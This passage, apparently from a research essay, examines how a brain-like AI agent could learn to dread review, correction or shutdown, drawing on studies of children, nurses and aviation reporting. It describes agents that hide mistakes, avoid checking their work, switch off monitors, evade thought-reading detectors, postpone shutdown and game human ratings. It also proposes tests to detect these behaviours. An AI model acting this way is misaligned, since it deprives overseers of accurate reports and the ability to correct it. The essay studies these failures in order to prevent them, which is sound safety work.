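Talwar and other colleagues later ran a randomised experiment with 372 children aged four to eight. McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn't work* reports that 251 of them peeked and 167 of those lied. Before asking the children whether they had peeked, the adult told some they would be in trouble if they had and told the others she wouldn't be cross. She also gave some of the children a reason to be honest.

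| Reason the adult gave for telling the truth | Lied when threatened with trouble | Lied when told she wouldn't be cross |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| It is the right thing to do | 86% | 45% |
| It would please her | 61% | 35% |

Each group contained only about 40 peekers, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The first row is surprising because the inequality predicts that a child who faces no punishment for peeking should admit it if there is any chance of getting caught in a lie. Perhaps the children didn't believe the adult, or found admitting it unpleasant in itself. Removing the threat helped a great deal once the children also had a reason to be honest.

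A company should therefore probably do more than promise its agent forgiveness. But both of the adult's reasons relied on the child wanting to please people or to be good, and a brain-like AGI would lack those drives by default. The company would have to supply another motive, such as a reward for reporting or pride in honesty.

Punishing concealment more harshly each time can also backfire. In a three-year study of 302 Singaporean families (National University of Singapore, 2026), harsh punishment at age seven predicted more lying and cheating at eight, which in turn predicted harsher punishment at nine. Beliefs such as "I shouldn't make mistakes" partly explained the link. The study was observational, so other causes are possible. Still, a company that responded to every hidden mistake with harsher punishment could get into the same cycle, as its agent came to dread anything to do with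 mistakes.

### Nurses and pilots

An agent's record improves when it hides its mistakes. Edmondson encountered this problem in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of drug errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals. She expected units with better leadership to have fewer recorded errors, but they had more.

Trained investigators had looked for errors over six months by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors, including near misses, per thousand patient days. The error rate correlated at 0.74 with staff ratings of the nurse manager's coaching. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. This ranking matched the error rates closely, with one exception.

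Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. The best evidence is that the correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that the chart reviews also found. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse in a similar unit who felt like a naughty two-year-old, while staff in open units trusted their colleagues not to make them feel worse.

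Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson says her data can't separate errors that staff made from errors that somebody detected. *Moderating Effects of Learning Climate on the Impact of RN Staffing* (Chang and Mark, 2011) later covered 279 nursing units in 146 hospitals and found a more complex relationship, in which the effect of a unit's learning climate apparently depended on its staffing. Even so, Edmondson's study points to a clear risk. If a company grades its agent on how few mistakes it reports, the most frightened agent could get the best grade. The company would need an equivalent of the chart reviews, a count of mistakes that doesn't depend on what the agent admits.

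Aviation regulators have tried to make it safe to report mistakes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked NASA to run a confidential reporting system in 1976. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA expected people to be less willing to report to an agency that could punish them. NASA cannot punish them, and according to InvestigateWest, pilots and controllers who report a mistake to it usually escape punishment by the FAA. NASA's safety bulletin *CALLBACK* says the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total.

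Those totals show that people use the system, but not what share of incidents they report. Changes over time are more informative. In 1997, a freedom-of-information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal what its reports contained. In 1998, it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007). A new Danish law, in force from 2001, made it illegal to disclose the reports and barred prosecutions based on them. A paper published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes a clear improvement in reporting after two years.

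In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers after a plane taking off from Amsterdam in 1998 had to stop because another aircraft was crossing the runway. The court found them partly to blame but didn't punish them. Journalist Julian Moxon writes that reports from controllers then fell by 50%. Neither country had a comparison group, and the figures come from aviation bodies that favoured confidential reporting. But Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern elsewhere, with reports rising sharply when systems become confidential and falling steeply when contributors face exposure.

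In the Dutch case, being prosecuted was enough to discourage reports, even without a penalty. An agent might learn to dread reporting if each report led to a hostile investigation, even if the company always forgave it. The company could copy the FAA and send reports to somebody with no influence over the agent's rewards. Reports would then no longer lead to punishment, so the agent would have less reason to associate the two. This would work less well if the recipient had to act on a report by, say, restricting the agent's access to files, because the agent might dislike the restriction as much as a punishment.

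### Mistakes the agent never notices

Confidential reporting doesn't help with a mistake that the agent hasn't noticed. In Edmondson's study, an evening nurse found a bag of the wrong drug hanging for a patient who had arrived more than 24 hours earlier. At least six professionals had been responsible for that patient. Fear may have played no part in this oversight, but it could similarly keep an agent from noticing its own mistakes.

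In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes explains why people find it hard to look for flaws in their own work. Someone who wants to open a coconut keeps the idea "and then the coconut will be open" in mind while searching for a way to do it. That idea is appealing, so it keeps the search going. Someone looking for flaws in their own design has to keep the idea "and then the widget will fail" in mind. That idea is unpleasant and makes the whole search unpleasant, so they tend to avoid starting and to give up at the slightest excuse. Byrnes thinks this is why companies often give the job to a "red team", a separate group who want to find a way for the plan to fail.

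Suppose our agent's interest in tidy work gives the thought "let me check what I deleted" a valence of +0.1, but the possibility of a mistake contributes −0.3. The total is −0.2, so the agent drops the thought and doesn't check. When it later says that it knows of no problems, it is telling the truth.

An agent can only avoid seeing so much because, as Byrnes points out, sensory input corrects its world model. Nobody sees cash in an empty wallet just because they want to. But desires influence where people look. In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Scott Alexander and his readers discuss why people readily notice a lion but leave a letter from the tax office unopened. One commenter suggests that the brain circuits that direct the eyes get rewarded when something scary or exciting turns up, while opening mail depends on the ordinary reward for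 things going well.

Other readers think the difference is how soon ignoring the facts has consequences. Ignoring a lion has consequences within minutes, but ignoring the tax office may have none for years. Alexander replies with the case of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but won't sell until retirement. The investor never mistakes a red arrow for a green one, even though no early consequence would correct the mistake. So perception does seem to have some protection from wishful thinking, but the investor could still stop checking the price. Similarly, the agent would see an error message in front of it, but it might put off running the test that would produce one.

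Involuntary attention has the opposite effect, because it keeps bringing the mind back to the danger. Byrnes describes a parent whose child has missed a curfew and who keeps imagining injuries, arrests and murders. Each thought is so unpleasant that the parent's brain throws it out, but the next one is about the same danger. He compares this to a severe itch, which makes it very hard to think about anything else. An agent with a similar mechanism could drop the thought "I deleted the wrong file" and then start thinking about the file again.

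Involuntary attention is most likely to overcome avoidance when something conspicuous triggers it, as the empty driveway does for the parent. For the agent, a colleague's message asking where the customer records are might be enough. Avoidance is more likely to prevail when nobody has pointed out a problem and the agent would have to ask itself what it might have broken. Most unreported mistakes are of this kind, at least at first.

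The mechanism can also hold attention on the wrong thing. Byrnes says it keeps a person's thoughts on the feeling of anxiety and whatever they associate with it. If the agent associates anxiety mainly with its reviewer, it could spend hours considering what the reviewer will think and never look at the file.

It is unclear how strong the anxiety needs to be. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that people search thoroughly for flaws only when they are close to desperate, or have been in the past, and that with less anxiety they miss the flaws or get overwhelmed and quit. Byrnes disagrees. He says he is very slightly anxious about publishing something embarrassing, and that this probably improves his writing. Both rely largely on personal experience, so a designer could hardly use their views to decide how strong to make the anxiety.

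If the company punishes concealment only when it can show that the agent knew about the mistake, an agent that never looks for mistakes avoids the extra penalty for concealment. The table shows the agent's average penalty per mistake when the company finds 30% of unreported mistakes.

| Company's rule | Notice and report | Notice and conceal | Never notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount, no extra penalty | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
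| 80% discount for reporting | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Concealment penalty of 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Under the penalty, an agent does better to report a mistake than to conceal it, but far better not to notice it at all. An agent that learned from these outcomes would stop checking its work. With the discount, noticing and reporting a mistake brings the smallest penalty. The company could instead penalize every unreported mistake, but it would then punish honest oversights as if they were cover-ups.

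Byrnes suggests making it less unpleasant to be wrong and attaching positive valence to the habit of checking. He notes that people seldom fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. A company could give its agent similarly quick feedback by running tests soon after each change, so that an unnoticed mistake causes the agent trouble the same day.

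One commenter suggests that an AI could have adjustable settings for assessing thoughts. Byrnes takes this to mean that the thought "the widget will fail" would count against a plan while the agent was choosing what to do, but be welcome while it was looking for flaws. He tentatively doubts this would work, because an agent probably needs to mix the two activities and decide how much time to give each. A second agent, acting as a red team and rewarded for finding faults in the first one's work, would avoid this difficulty.

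To choose a remedy, the company needs to know whether the agent failed to notice its mistake or noticed it but didn't report it. The agent's later behaviour can help distinguish the two. An agent that knows it deleted the file will probably avoid steps that depend on it, or quietly rebuild it, while one that hasn't noticed will try to open it.

### Training language models to confess

OpenAI published a method in 2025 for training language models to report their own misbehaviour. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes it, the model answers a request and then writes a separate confession. Trainers reward honesty in the confession separately from performance on the task, so a model that cheated on a test doesn't lose its reward for the test by admitting it. In terms of the inequality, this is a d of 1 plus a reward for reporting. The confessions seldom left out misbehaviour.

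Learning to be honest about small things may also make a model more honest about larger ones. The same paper describes work by Li and colleagues, who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then became more willing to admit to hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

The method needs a person or another AI to judge whether a confession is honest, and the model could learn to confess only to what the judge can check. *Split Personality Training* raises the further concern that honesty training could make the model worse at its ordinary tasks because it changes the same weights. Its own method puts the honest persona in a separate set of weights, which stays switched off while the main model works. This protects the main model's performance, but it also means the training can't make the main model quicker to notice its mistakes.

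Keeping the two rewards apart would be harder in a brain-like AGI. It could foresee that people would act on its confession, perhaps by cancelling its project. The thought of confessing could then become aversive, even if the reward function never punished confessing.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to honest reporting when the reward doesn't depend on it. They started with a small language model that had learned to admit when it failed an arithmetic puzzle, then trained it with rewards only for solving the puzzles. They repeated this 20 times. The resulting models had fairly similar success rates, from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

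On average, the models admitted 63% of their failures, close to the original model's 68%, and half of them admitted more than it did. Rewarding only success therefore didn't consistently make the models admit fewer failures, but it left the rate largely to chance. The rate ranged from 19% to 85% even when the only thing that changed was tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic. The models' use of a meaningless polite phrase varied just as widely when training gave no rule for it, so the instability isn't specific to admitting failure and doesn't suggest dread.

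One finding resembles a fear attaching to the wrong concept. When an answer fails, this kind of training can discourage everything in the response, including an honest admission at the end. Feng and colleagues checked 517 groups of responses and found that the training signal discouraged reporting in all of them. When they protected the admissions from this penalty in three pairs of training runs, reporting rose by 19 percentage points on average. Larger follow-ups didn't show that this protection made the models more consistent with each other, so the misplaced penalty explains only part of what happened.

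The experiments also suggest that noticing and reporting can fail separately. On the arithmetic puzzles, telling the models that a checker had found the answer wrong did little to make their admissions more consistent, while supplying the first few words of a report had a larger effect. On a grid task, by contrast, the models rarely checked their answers properly until the researchers added examples of checking to the training. Feng and colleagues say they can't tell whether a model that stayed silent had recognised its mistake.

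Directly rewarding reports worked in their coding experiments as long as the model still reported some failures. Once it stopped, there were no reports to reward. An agent that dreaded reporting enough to stop altogether would present the same problem, and the company would have to prompt the first reports another way, perhaps by asking about specific files.

Feng and colleagues also tried penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed answers. In a larger model, this reduced the share of failures it falsely claimed as successes from 27% to 14%, and the share it stayed silent about from 21% to 2%. The smaller models lost some of their ability to solve puzzles. Feng and colleagues present the penalty as a way to preserve an existing habit, so a company would need to start with an agent that reported its mistakes honestly, before punishment had taught it to dread doing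 so.

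## How far designers can choose what the agent fears

The penalty that Feng and colleagues tested can protect an honest habit only if the model already has one. A company that plans ahead has more options, because it can influence its agent's fears before they form. Nobody has tried these options on a brain-like AGI, so the case for each rests mostly on arithmetic, argument and comparison with people.

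### The mix of experience

The agent in the earlier example came to dread review exactly as much as poor work, because it did good and poor work equally often and each was reviewed half the time. A company can change that result by changing how often each combination of work quality and review occurs.

Let h be the number of harmless reviews, in which a reviewer looks at good work. Let u be the number of failures that nobody reviews, and c the number that a reviewer catches and punishes. The weights settle when the errors for each concept cancel out:

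u(0 − w_P) + c(−1 − w_P − w_O) = 0

h(0 − w_O) + c(−1 − w_P − w_O) = 0

Both lines contain the same second term, so u × w_P must equal h × w_O. The ratio of the dread of poor work to the dread of review is therefore h/u, the number of harmless reviews divided by the number of unreviewed failures. With nine harmless reviews, one unreviewed failure and one punished failure, w_P settles at −9/19 (about −0.47) and w_O at −1/19 (about −0.05). Catching and punishing more failures strengthens both dreads but doesn't change their ratio.

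The ratio depends on how good the agent is as well as on what the reviewers do.

| Agent and review policy | Valence of poor work | Valence of review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of work is poor; reviewers check half of all tasks at random | −0.47 | −0.05 |
| 90% of work is poor; reviewers check half of all tasks at random | −0.09 | −0.82 |
| 10% of work is poor; reviewers check half of the failures and no good work | 0 | −1 |
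| 10% of work is poor; reviewers check everything | −1 | 0 |

Busy reviewers tend to look only at work that seems suspicious. If they are good at spotting it but don't have time for all of it, they end up with the third policy, which teaches the agent to dread only review. The beginner in the second row has a similar problem because it does little good work for anyone to review. A company could start the beginner on easy tasks or hold back punishment until most of its work is good.

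These figures leave out the baseline term. If the agent also learns a baseline value for every thought, unreviewed good work starts to affect the ratio, which falls from 9:1 to 5:1 in the first row.

The gain disappears once the agent has a sharper concept, that of getting caught. It can then predict every case exactly, and in the first three rows its dread of unreviewed poor work fades to zero. Making unreviewed failures rare only slows this down. In the last row, no failure goes unreviewed, so an agent that already dreads poor work at −1 makes no prediction errors to learn from, and the dread stays. But it would start to fade as soon as the company stopped checking everything.

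A company also can't control an AGI's training environment forever. One reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* suggested thinking of the reward function as the start of an "alignment curriculum", in which people teach an AI much as they raise a child. Byrnes agreed that designers have to plan the reward function and the training environment together. But he expects an AGI to keep learning after its release, in a real world that its programmers can hardly control. He also thinks no environment can make up for a bad enough reward function.

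### Catching failures without a reviewer

Suppose the company adds a monitor that detects some of the failures no reviewer saw, for example by recording crashes. If the company then punishes unreviewed poor work with probability q, that work has an average value of −q. An agent with the sharper concept gives poor work itself a weight of −q, and getting caught by a reviewer adds only −(1 − q). If q is 0.8, the weights are −0.8 and −0.2.

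The monitor reduces what the agent gains from hiding a bad file. Without the monitor, the agent gets a relief of 1 from either hiding the file from a reviewer or fixing it. With the monitor, fixing the file still brings a relief of 1, but hiding it brings only 0.2, so the agent will hide the file only if fixing it takes at least 0.8 more effort than hiding it. The agent with coarse concepts also improves. If the four situations are equally common, its weights settle at −0.87 for poor work and −0.07 for review.

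Any such monitor is a form of oversight that the agent can learn about. If the monitor records crashes but misses leaked data, the agent can form the concept of "poor work that the monitor detects". It will then value that work at −1 and other poor work at 0, just as it can learn to distinguish lies that get caught from lies that don't. The agent also has a new reason to interfere with the monitor, because switching it off would raise the value of unreviewed poor work from −0.8 to 0.

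Random checks make it harder for the agent to learn which failures will go unnoticed. The company could wait until the agent has finished, then examine a random 80% of the unreviewed files. Nothing about a file would predict whether it will be picked, so the agent could not learn a concept that separates failures that will be checked from those that won't. Random checks don't help with faults that the examiners can't recognise, and these matter most as the agent becomes more skilled than the examiners.

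### Writing the fear in directly

A company could reverse Byrnes's 2023 "plan for mediocre alignment" by editing a trained agent's critic to make "failing the project" strongly aversive, without using any triggers.

The first difficulty is finding the right concept. If the company looks for activity that occurs while the agent reads reports of failed projects, it may find the concept of reading a report. The company would have to check that the same activity occurs when the agent's own project is going wrong and nobody has written a report about it.

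Even if the company attached dread to exactly the concept it intended, the dread would spread to other thoughts containing that concept. The thought "I should tell my supervisor that the project is failing" includes failure, which the company has given a valence of −1. If the valence of a thought is roughly the sum of its parts, the agent will keep quiet unless the other parts of the thought add up to more than +1. The company would therefore need a second edit, attaching a large positive valence to catching a failure early.

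Byrnes has since grown more doubtful about the method because concepts change as the agent learns. He describes a concept as a fuzzy bundle of associations, so a motivation attached to one rests on "a foundation of shifting sand". Problems arise when a new situation fits only some of these associations. His example, for an agent that values being helpful, is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith.

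A person in that position would keep thinking about the case and see how they felt about it. An AGI's response would depend on its code. Byrnes suggests that it might form a preference more or less at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or replace the old concept with new ones that start out neutral. In that last case, a carefully installed dread of failure would disappear.

He also warns that people underestimate this problem. "Human flourishing" partly means "good", so people judge whether some strange future counts as flourishing by their own sense of what is good, which makes the concept seem easy to extend to new cases. "Failure" likewise partly means "bad". A designer can tell at once that a program has failed if it passes its tests by deleting them, but an agent has to rely on whatever associations it has learned and may not agree.

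Some researchers hope to find concepts precise enough to stay the same however the agent's understanding changes. Byrnes says this isn't obviously doomed, but he knows of no concept that is precise, safe for a powerful AGI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful against other, dangerous AGIs. A concept that triggers dread wouldn't have to meet such a high standard, since dread would be one motive among several. But the precise concepts that come to mind, such as "the test returned an error", are the flawed triggers the company was trying to avoid.

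A reader of the same essay doubts that a simple aversion would hold back a very capable agent in any case. The reader imagines walking to work through a passage that smells terrible. Disliking the smell gives the walker no reason to object to wearing a mask that blocks it. Similarly, an agent's dread of failure wouldn't give it a reason to reject a plan to stop feeling the dread. The reader suggests that an AI might even use a kind of exposure therapy on itself to weaken an inconvenient aversion.

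### Rewards that read thoughts

A reward function can respond to what an agent thinks as well as to what it does. Suppose a detector reads the agent's internal activity, and the reward function punishes the agent whenever the agent believes its work is poor. This doesn't require a reviewer or test to be present, so the agent's fear can't attach to either of them.

Many AI safety researchers think this kind of training is a terrible idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes the common worry that the method will be fragile and will make the detectors useless for auditing. It still defends researching the method, as distinct from using it to train AGI.

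*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), also by Byrnes, agrees with the critics about language models but argues that a brain-like AGI would avoid the most obvious form of the problem. Such an AGI keeps its beliefs in a world model that learns from prediction errors, while reward changes only its desires, which are separate. If the detector reads the world model, punishment doesn't directly push the beliefs into a form that the detector can't read. A language model uses the same weights for beliefs and desires, so punishment can change what the detector reads.

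Byrnes added a correction to the essay. Suppose the agent already has two deceptive plans, one that sets off the detector and one that doesn't. The reward can't create the second plan directly. But if the agent happens to try it and it works, the agent will use it more often. A plan that only partly evades the detector could also earn some reward, and the agent could improve it step by step.

He thinks something similar happens in people. He speculates that some autistic adults find the innate reaction to eye contact overwhelming and have learned since childhood to direct their attention in ways that avoid triggering it. They still understand when somebody is angry with them, but without having the usual reaction. An agent might likewise know that its work is poor but think about it in a way that doesn't trigger the detector.

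A more basic problem with making the agent dread poor work is that the reward function would punish it for noticing mistakes, since that is how it comes to believe its work is poor. The agent's world model might stay accurate about everything the agent examined, but the thought "let me check my work" would acquire a negative valence, so the agent would examine less. It would be safer to punish the agent only when it believes its work is poor and submits it anyway. Even then, it could escape punishment by not checking, so the company would also have to reward it for finding faults.

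One reader proposed using gradient routing to create the same separation in ordinary neural networks. Gradient routing confines a training signal to chosen parts of a network, so the signal from the detector would change only the parts responsible for desires. The reader wasn't sure that such parts exist, or that anyone could create them without making the network less capable. Another reader doubted that the brain has such a system for anything as complicated as caring about other minds. Byrnes says only that the approach isn't obviously doomed and deserves more study.

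### Deciding when fears may change

The simplest way to protect a useful fear is to let the agent learn for a while and then freeze its desires, but Byrnes doubts this would work. Stopping early is standard in machine learning when a model learns the true pattern before the noise, but here the desire that designers want may not be the simpler one. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require the agent to track what another person believes. Byrnes expects the agent to learn the second one first, because the person's annoyance is immediate. Learning that a reviewer is displeased is also easier than learning what makes code bad, so a company that stopped early might preserve a fear of reviewers rather than a fear of writing bad code.

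He puts more hope in blocking some updates and allowing others. For example, the company could let the agent's feelings about review change only during reviews of good work. In the worked example, the weight on review would then stay at zero however many failures reviewers punished. But the company would need to know where those feelings are stored. It faces the same difficulty in keeping concepts about people out of credit assignment.

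Blocking updates might also make the agent less capable, because learned desires save it from working out every step from scratch. Byrnes thinks designers could probably allow these useful updates as long as the resulting desires stayed weak.

Planned exposure requires less knowledge of how the agent works inside. If a company schedules harmless reviews, each one removes a fixed share of the agent's remaining dread. At a learning rate of 0.1, 29 reviews bring a valence of −1 above −0.05. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, harmless reviews before the first punishment have no effect, because an agent that expects nothing bad has no prediction error to learn from. The company should therefore spread the reviews throughout training. It should also hold them in different settings, because extinction often leaves some of the fear in place, and the fear can return in a new setting.

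The same approach could work for correction and shutdown. Reviewers could point out small errors in projects that have already succeeded, and the company could shut the agent down on a fixed schedule, so that shutdowns follow good days as often as bad ones. All of this works only if the learning rule treats an uneventful experience as an outcome of zero.

The company still has to decide whether the agent's dread should keep changing after training. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes calls this the visceral reaction updating dilemma. Suppose the company has used ratings from human reviewers to teach its agent to dread writing code that people can't follow. If the dread keeps updating, it follows the ratings, and the agent may eventually find a way to get good ratings for code that nobody understands. If the dread stops updating, it stays attached to an old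 concept. Years later, when machines write and read nearly all code, "code that people can't follow" may cover almost everything the agent does, or nothing that matters.

Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable. He says he has repeatedly rejected one approach because of the first problem, then the next because of the second. He now thinks people face the same dilemma with or without AGI, and he leans towards letting the updating continue, as it does in human life, with the agent using its own foresight to protect the values it cares about most. He thinks keeping new technology away from the agent wouldn't fully avoid the problem, because the agent could overhaul its concepts just by thinking hard about philosophy.

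Continued updating seems the better choice for misplaced dread, since a frozen fear of reviewers can never improve. But the company can't expect to find a safe point between too much updating and too little because, as one reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* pointed out, an agent can have both problems at once. It could keep an early fear of reviewers that no longer updates and still learn to game its ratings.

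Another reader suggested building an AI that predicts where a series of changes to itself will lead, so that it can refuse the ones that end in something terrible, such as torture. But it is hard to prevent the AI from using the same foresight to protect an arbitrary concept it started with, like a fear learned from one careless reviewer.

A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* questions whether an agent would be so lost in new situations. The commenter thinks people get much of their morality from culture, which their world models learn from outside, and from reasoning that extends it. For most of history, hardly anyone objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day. Some people now care deeply about distant strangers' suffering because they have encountered the idea often enough for it to change what they feel. Claude Opus, a language model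 made by Anthropic, can already reason this way about fairly unfamiliar cases, and the commenter would rather be ruled by something with its morality than by a randomly chosen person.

Byrnes replied that he might have missed something and was rethinking that part of his argument. But he attributes the good behaviour of language models mainly to imitating people, which he doesn't expect a brain-like AGI to do. He also thinks people absorb culture, especially from those they look up to, because innate drives make them want to. On his view, an agent could learn everything people have written about what counts as a failure and still not care. Culture could help it judge a new case if the company had first made it want to judge such cases as people would.

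### Pride in place of dread

A company might do better to motivate its agent with something other than dread. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes favours an AGI that takes pride in discovering the truth and sharing it. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, and he prefers it only because the others seem worse.

The plan starts from an innate drive that Byrnes calls Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant when somebody we like or admire thinks well of us. People form a habit of imagining how they would look to such a person, and this develops into pride. Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. Bob's friends may think knowing about wine is impressive. Or Bob may love wine first, come to admire people who know about it, and so feel proud of knowing about it himself.

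For an AGI, Byrnes prefers to start from something the agent already enjoys. The designers would make confusion unpleasant for the agent and understanding pleasant. The agent might then come to admire honesty and clarity, and to take pride in them. Starting from other people's approval is riskier. People sometimes approve of dishonest work, but they always express their approval when they give it, so an agent is likely to pursue the expression of approval rather than honesty. Byrnes also thinks that "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than "honesty".

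Dislike of confusion has one clear advantage over dread, which is that it gives the agent more reason to investigate its own mistakes. Suppose the software agent deletes the wrong file and its tests start to behave strangely. If it dreads mistakes, it can feel better by not looking into the cause, whereas if it dislikes confusion, it feels better when it finds the cause, even if that was its own mistake. It might still settle for a convenient wrong explanation, but further strange results would confuse it again.

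But pride can bring dread back. Byrnes says he is averse to failing at being honest and correct, even in private. An agent that took pride in being correct could find its own mistakes very unpleasant and avoid noticing them. The company would want it to take pride in finding and admitting errors instead, but nobody knows how to make an agent's pride that specific. Byrnes says he is hazy about parts of the mechanism, and the pessimistic side of his inner dialogue calls the scheme a "convoluted Rube Goldberg plan". The plan also requires social drives that a brain-like AGI would lack by default.

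### Risk aversion in place of dread

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. The ideal is a utility function of the form

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how risk-averse it is. However rich the AI becomes, its utility never goes above 1. Suppose α is 0.01 and the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it a vast fortune and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. Rebelling is then worth about 0.5. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating, cooperation is worth more when

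0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which is true from about $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, this comes to about 10 cents a day.

Unlike dread, this is a preference about gambles, so it doesn't need a cue that could be the wrong one. Thornley and MacAskill also argue that it is a broad target and easy to reward accurately. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the necessary payment rises to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which they think a company could afford for a superintelligent AI's work.

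The method is better suited to preventing rebellion than to producing careful work. To motivate careful work, the company would have to pay for it and would again need some way to measure it. Too much risk aversion also causes bad behaviour. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that would rather take a 99% chance of stealing $10 than accept a 51% chance of $394.

An agent could hide its mistakes for the same reason. Suppose a company promises $200 for reporting a mistake but pays only 90% of the time, while an agent that says nothing always gets $50. With α at 0.01, the agent reports the mistake, because reporting is worth 0.78 to it and saying nothing is worth 0.39. With α at 0.05, it says nothing, because reporting is worth 0.90 and saying nothing is worth 0.92.

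Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that the proposal works only if the AI thinks people are more likely to pay it than a rebellion is to succeed, so it would fail with an AI that is almost certain of winning. They expect weaker AIs to come first, and suggest paying these AIs to reveal any bad goals and to help with safety research.

Byrnes argues that an AI has little reason to give honest advice about a dangerous rival if people are likely to ignore it. He adds that the AI could instead give flattering advice, collect $500 today and let the disaster happen later. An AI that would give up a chance at everything for a modest sum now might well do this, because it is the same kind of trade.

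Byrnes also sees a dilemma over how much freedom to give the AI. If people approve only plans they understand, they may reject good ones, so the AI does better to offer plans that sound appealing. If they let it carry out plans they don't understand, it can take what it wants at no risk, and their payments no longer matter. The commenter who defended the proposal replied that this kind of AI doesn't become bolder as it gets richer, so even small payments keep their effect. But the commenter conceded that Byrnes had found a flaw, and that the proposal fails if trusting the AI completely wouldn't keep people safe.

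Moderate risk aversion looks useful as a second safeguard for an agent that a company can still control. It wouldn't correct a misplaced fear, and a risk-averse agent that also dreaded review would still have a reason to avoid it.

### Checks before deployment

A company can't assume any of these methods has worked, so it needs to test the agent before deploying it. The most informative tests remove the punishment and keep the thing the agent might wrongly fear.

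| Check | Possible sign of misplaced dread | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer looks at good work, and no punishment can follow | The agent delays submitting it or withholds files | An equally long interruption with no reviewer |
| A reviewer corrects a small error after the project has succeeded | The agent disputes an obvious error or avoids that reviewer afterwards | An automatic tool reports the same error |
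| The company shuts the agent down at a scheduled time with its work saved | The agent closes the warning or tries to postpone the shutdown | An equally long pause with the same notice, during which the agent stays on |

A correction usually comes with bad news, so correcting the agent after a success helps separate its reaction to the correction from its reaction to the news. If the agent reacts badly even when its rating is already safe, it probably finds the correction itself aversive. If it also reacts strongly in the comparison, that would suggest another cause, such as a dislike of interruptions or of being wrong.

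A brain-like AGI also has a critic, so the company could read the valence directly, much as Langosco and colleagues did with their game-playing agent. This could reveal dread too weak to change the agent's behavior in the test. But the company would have to know what the agent was thinking about at the time.

The company should also check that the agent still dreads poor work, as intended. It could plant a flaw that no reviewer or monitor would detect, let the agent come across it, and see whether the agent fixes it. An agent that passes the other three checks but ignores this flaw may simply not dread poor work.

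Each test is also an experience the agent can learn from, so the company should test copies of the agent and discard the copies afterwards. It should test them in unfamiliar settings as well as those from training. It also needs to run many trials, because even if an agent shows no avoidance in 300 harmless reviews, its true avoidance rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence).

How the company responds to a failed check also matters. Goodfire's *intentional design* describes current AI development as guess-and-check, in which developers train a system, evaluate it, adjust the training and repeat, hoping the evaluations catch everything they care about. Goodfire has a commercial interest in offering an alternative, but the danger is real here. If the company training the agent keeps adjusting the training until the agent passes, the misplaced fear may be gone, or it may appear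 only in situations the checks don't cover. The company should save some checks until it has stopped making changes.

Passing a test is most convincing when the agent can't tell the test from ordinary work. Because a brain-like AGI keeps learning, a pass is evidence only about the agent as it was on the day of the test. One careless reviewer could give the agent a new fear the following week, so the company would have to repeat the tests for as long as it used the agent.
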